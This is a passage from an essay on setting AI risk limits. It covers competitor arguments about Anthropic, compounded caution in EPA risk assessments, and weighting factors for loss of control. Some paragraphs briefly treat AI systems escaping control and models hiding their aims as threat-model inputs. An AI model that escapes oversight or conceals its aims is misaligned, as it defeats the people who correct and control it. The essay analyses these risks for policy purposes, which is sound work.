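Anthropic's argument about competitors is the best case for letting a company exceed a limit it can't meet. Suppose its models add 10 expected deaths a year and its rivals' models add 100. If Anthropic withdrew its models and its customers moved to rivals with weaker safeguards, the rivals' total might rise to 115, which is more than the original combined total of 110. But if the rivals had depended on Anthropic's work and slowed down without it, their total might fall to 95. Withdrawal makes things worse only if it increases the rivals' total by more than 10 expected deaths a year.

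There is reason to expect that a pause by Anthropic would slow its competitors somewhat. According to Thezvi's summary of the August report, Anthropic speeds them up in several ways. Some train their models on the output of Anthropic's models or use Claude in their own research. Anthropic's discoveries spread, and its success encourages investors to fund others. Thezvi adds that being behind seems to have made OpenAI push harder. Karnofsky, however, expects a pause in today's political climate to help rivals. A company may go through a long period in which it can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. If it paused then, Karnofsky thinks, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

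The argument also works better in some domains than in others. An attacker who wants biological help needs only one suitable model, so Anthropic's restraint could prevent an attack if no other model can help, but may make little difference if a rival already offers an equally capable model without filters. With loss of control, though, each system could escape by itself. Even if a rival's system had a 50% chance of escaping, adding a second system with an independent 10% chance would raise the chance of at least one escape to 55%. A company can't assume that its own contribution is negligible because a rival is reckless.

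Anthropic has made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Thezvi notes that these promises don't cover the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this leaves the decision to the company.

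Any company can argue that its competitors would continue without it. If three companies each add 40 expected deaths and all make this argument, the total stays at 120. If society should tolerate at most 60, then 120 is too many, even if no single company can fix it. A government that can bind all three companies cannot use the same argument to raise the limit to 120. GovAI's reviewers conclude that if Anthropic is right about competition, it should push harder for regulation.

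In its policy, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk competitors already create. If that comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Outsiders can then see that a company is exceeding a limit because of its rivals, instead of being told that the limit was too strict.

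A developer can also justify only so much risk on the grounds that it is hard to reduce. In the example where rivals' risk would rise by 15 expected deaths if Anthropic withdrew, Anthropic could justify adding 10. But if its next model would raise its own contribution to 20, withdrawing would lower expected deaths by 5, however hard that risk was to reduce.

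## Do several reasons for strictness add up, or count the same thing twice?

Most sound reasons for a stricter limit support only a small adjustment, but a regulator who accepts several reasons may multiply the adjustments together. Suppose a regulator makes the limit on loss of control 2 times stricter because the harm is irreversible, 3 times because the disaster would be so large, 2 times because people dread it, and 1.5 times because its probability is ambiguous. Then k = 2 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 18.

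If the equal rule tolerates 100 expected deaths a year in each domain, a k of 18 lowers the limit for loss of control to 5.6. For a loss of control that directly killed 80 million people, the tolerated yearly probability would fall from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 14.4 million. The regulator never decided on 18, and might well have refused if asked to accept 18 expected deaths from cyberattacks to avoid one from loss of control.

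### Where the reasons overlap

Dread overlaps with the other three reasons. People dread hazards that could kill many at once and that nobody can control, and Slovic's 1987 review adds danger to future generations. A regulator who has already raised k for size and irreversibility would count them twice by raising it again for dread. If the dread factor comes from asking people how much stricter they want a limit to be, their answers will probably also reflect how new and poorly understood the hazard is, which the ambiguity factor already covers. The rest of dread is mostly about the victims' lack of consent, which is about the same in every domain, so the dread factor falls from 2 to 1.

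Size and irreversibility overlap too. As an illustration, the factor of 3 for size might stand for 160 million knock-on deaths, as hospitals and food supplies fail, on top of 80 million direct deaths. The factor of 2 for irreversibility might stand for another 80 million deaths in later years, because people can't correct the AI systems they depend on. But some people would belong to both groups, such as those who starve because nobody can regain control of the power grid. If half of the later deaths are already among the knock-on deaths, the total is 80 + 160 + 40, or 280 million. That is 3.5 times the direct toll, while multiplying the two factors would give 6 times.

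Even with no overlap, the total would be 320 million, or 4 times the direct toll. Multiplying the direct toll by both 2 and 3 gives 480 million, which is right only if losing the ability to correct AI doubles the knock-on deaths as well as the direct ones.

The regulator can keep the ambiguity factor of 1.5 if it has used the mean probability and is still averse to ambiguity. If the estimate already uses a deliberately high probability, the factor counts that caution twice. With the factor, k is 3.5 × 1 × 1.5, or about 5. A regulator who includes all 280 million deaths in severity, H, needs a k of only 1.5. Both methods give a tolerated probability of 1 in 4.2 million a year.

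The table shows how k changes when the regulator changes one judgement at a time.

| Judgement | k, relative to direct deaths |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 |
| The dread factor stays at 2 | 10.5 |
| Losing the ability to correct AI also doubles the knock-on deaths | 9 |
| All the later deaths are already among the knock-on deaths | 4.5 |
| The regulator is indifferent to ambiguity | 3.5 |
| There are 40 million knock-on deaths, not 160 million | 3 |

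Dread makes the biggest difference but has the weakest support, since most of the British rail surveys found little or no premium for it. The number of knock-on deaths matters almost as much, but researchers can at least model it.

Extinction is a special case because its size and its permanence both come mostly from the loss of future generations, so a regulator who includes future people in H has counted both. Including them in H instead of applying k doesn't always loosen the limit. If extinction would mean losing 200 billion present and future lives, the equal rule tolerates a risk of 1 in 2 billion a year. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today and setting k at 18 gives a laxer limit of 1 in 1.4 billion.

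### Stacked margins in environmental regulation

Environmental regulators have long faced a similar problem, because they estimate the risk from a chemical by multiplying several uncertain quantities. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a cautious value at almost every step. Its assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Their estimates for the most exposed person assumed a whole lifetime spent outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones. When they converted doses from mice to humans, they scaled by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimate about 13-fold.

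Each choice was defensible, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning solvent, analysts considered just two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew which estimate was closest to the truth, but an analyst following the EPA's standard procedure would have picked the cautious value for every factor.

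Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The EPA's cautious values produced risk estimates 27 times as high as average values did. With average values, cleanup would have been optional at more than 40% of the sites that required it. The study compared two calculations without checking either against actual cancers, so it measures how much caution the EPA added but can't show that the lower figure was right.

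Small margins can produce much of this. The EPA's standard assumptions were that a resident drank 2 litres of local water a day for 30 years. *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) reports that adults drank an average of 1.26 litres a day and homeowners stayed about 11.4 years. Those two assumptions alone make the estimated exposure 4.2 times as high as the averages would.

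Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls the problem "creeping safety" and analyses it for risks that are the product of several independent, skewed quantities. Suppose an assessor multiplies three such quantities, all equally uncertain, using a value for each that has a 5% chance of being too low. The resulting estimate is far more cautious than those values, with only about a 0.2% chance of being too low.

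How much this inflates the estimate depends on how uncertain the quantities are. If each cautious value is 5 times the median, the assessor's estimate is 125 times the median risk. An estimate with a true 5% chance of being too low would be only 16 times the median, so the assessor overshoots by a factor of about 8. If each cautious value is only 1.25 times the median, the assessor overshoots by about a third. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) used the ratio between these two estimates to examine five published analyses and some simpler cases. It found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

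The EPA had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of the people exposed at a cleaned-up site should face a risk above its target. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the agency then issued methods that were far more protective than this.

In 2004 EPA staff replied that real assessments mix cautious values with average ones, and that when one quantity varies much more than the rest, the value chosen for it largely determines how cautious the result is. They also cited a study of people exposed to several carcinogens, in which adding up the cautious estimates gave totals 2 to 5 times the central ones. That is much lower than 27, but it comes from adding separate risks. Adjustment factors are multiplied, so the Superfund comparison is the closer parallel.

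### What uneven caution costs

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that assessors exaggerate some risks more than others, which can put the risks in the wrong order. Exaggerating every risk equally would preserve the order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on these estimates will protect people from the less dangerous substance.

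Estimates of AI risk could easily go wrong in this way. Researchers can compare estimates of cyber risk with records of real attacks, which limits how exaggerated the estimates can be. An estimate of loss of control depends on a longer chain of guesses, and researchers could add a margin to each one. If they doubled five guesses, the risk would look 32 times as high before the regulator applied any k.

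Money spent on an exaggerated risk isn't available for a real one. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, studied 145 sites where cleanup would cost $2.2 billion and prevent an estimated 731 cancers over 30 years. Larger projects costing less than $5 million per cancer prevented would prevent 704 of those cancers for $72 million. At the median site, preventing one cancer would cost $384 million. A single site in California accounted for 652 of the cancers, so the split depends partly on which sites were sampled. Cleaning up only the sites with the lowest cost per cancer prevented would also have left many people exposed to chemicals that cause other illnesses.

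Too much caution can also hide the most important risks. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide for British nuclear engineers, describes overcautious safety cases as relatively common. They are larger and more complex than necessary, and they list many shortfalls at one plant when a similar or more hazardous plant has few or none. Nichols and Zeckhauser worry that officials who know the estimates are inflated will start to discount them, and may then ignore a serious warning.

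### The case for stacking margins

The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of an expert committee wrote in 1994, defends cautious assumptions partly because assessors leave things out. They may not know about a route by which a chemical reaches people, or that two chemicals are more harmful together than separately. Such discoveries seem more likely to raise the estimated risk than to lower it, although people could also turn out to be more resistant than expected. Some of the EPA's critics similarly complained that it assessed chemicals one at a time when many people are exposed to several.

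This argument applies well to AI. Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe, for example, may be missing a ninth. Suppose the eight routes add up to a 0.1% yearly probability, and a regulator thinks they cover only two-thirds of the danger, so the estimate should be 0.15%. If the people who test the model, the people who estimate the risk and the people who set the limit each raise the figure by 50% for the same missing routes, it becomes 0.34%.

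The appendix also points out that a cautious value may not be cautious when uncertainty is very wide. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median, and a value with a 10% chance of being too low is 19 times the median. If it could easily be wrong by a factor of 25, the mean is about as high as a value with a 5% chance of being too low. Stacking such values might therefore not overstate the expected harm. This is a good defence of the EPA against the charge that its estimates must be far too high, but a weaker defence of stacking, because a regulator who calculates the mean directly gets the right answer however wide the uncertainty is.

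The appendix's third argument compares a regulator to someone catching a plane, who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late. That is a good reason to add a margin, but only once. If a travel agent, a taxi driver and the traveller each allow an extra half hour for the same traffic jam, the traveller will probably spend an unnecessary hour at the airport.

### Trading one risk for another

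A limit in one domain can also raise the risk in another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* uses "target risk" for the danger a rule is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger the rule creates or increases. A countervailing risk is easy for the regulator to overlook when it is of a different kind or falls on different people. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strict rule of precaution gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, puts someone at risk.

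Uneven caution makes these trades harder to judge. When the EPA proposed a sharp cut in the lead allowed in petrol in the 1980s, critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser explain that the estimates of harm from benzene and lead weren't comparable. The EPA based the benzene estimate on workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times as much as the public did, assumed that the risk shrank in proportion to the dose, and applied the result to the whole population. The lead estimate counted only effects that researchers had observed near current exposures, and its heart disease figure covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

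The lead rule survived because its expected benefit was so much larger than the expected harm. The EPA thought it might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, while the estimate for benzene from petrol stations was fewer than four cancers. Further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene anyway, because leaded petrol was ruining the devices that clean car exhaust. If the estimates had been closer, the extra caution about benzene could have blocked a rule that saved lives.

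OpenAI faced this kind of tradeoff in 2026, when it accepted that limiting access to Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Any flaw that defenders would have found with Astra stays unfixed for longer, and an attacker using another model may find it first.

Suppose a regulator set k at 18 for cyberattacks, which would allow 5.6 expected deaths a year. Giving a model to vetted defenders might cause 10 expected deaths, because some of them would misuse it or let it leak, but prevent 30 by getting flaws repaired sooner. The limit would forbid this, so 20 more people would be expected to die. The regulator's mistake is counting the deaths the model causes but not the ones it prevents. If deaths from cyberattacks deserve extra weight, the same weight applies to the deaths defenders prevent, so giving them access is better at any k.

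A strict limit in one domain can also increase the risk in another. AI companies need good cyber defences to stop thieves from stealing their models, including models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A cyber limit that kept the best defensive tools from these companies could increase the biological risk. A strict limit can also use up scarce staff. If a company moved ten researchers from loss of control to biological safeguards, it might prevent 5 expected deaths from biological attacks but allow 8 more from loss of control, and the move would look like a success to anyone who checked only the biological results.

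### One factor for each remaining reason

A regulator can avoid most of this double counting by putting everything measurable into the estimate of expected harm before considering k. Severity should include knock-on deaths and how many years the harm would last. Probability should be a mean, with an allowance for missing routes to harm and for safeguards that fail unnoticed. The regulator should also subtract the deaths a model would prevent and add those the limit would cause in other domains. Assessors can publish a cautious figure next to the mean, but the regulator should compare only the mean with the limit.

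Values come in after the risk has been estimated. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if people think cancer is a worse way to die, the government should openly give cancer deaths more weight rather than pretend they are more likely. They compare this to a reading programme for struggling pupils. A school may value those pupils' progress more highly, but it shouldn't exaggerate how much they have learned.

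Each remaining reason should get one factor, and the regulator should state what the reason covers that the estimate doesn't and how the factors combine. Some reasons, such as aversion to ambiguity, apply to all the expected harm, so their factors multiply. Others add a separate loss, which should be added to the total. If the regulator judged the loss of self-government to be as bad as the deaths, and the loss of a unique culture to be half as bad, k would be 1 + 1 + 0.5, or 2.5, rather than the 3 it would get by multiplying 2 by 1.5.

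For loss of control, the published entry might give a factor of 1.5 for ambiguity because current tests can't rule out a model that hides its aims. The regulator should set the factor before it knows which models the factor would block. It should also name a review date, perhaps a year away, and the evidence that would change the number. The tenfold margin for children in US pesticide law already works partly this way, since new data can change it.

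Without a review date, a factor can stay in place after the reason for it is gone, as the Delaney clause did. Suppose researchers develop a test that reliably exposes hidden aims. The estimated probability would fall if models passed and rise if they failed, perhaps by much more than 1.5 times. Either result would remove most of the ambiguity, so the factor should return to 1.
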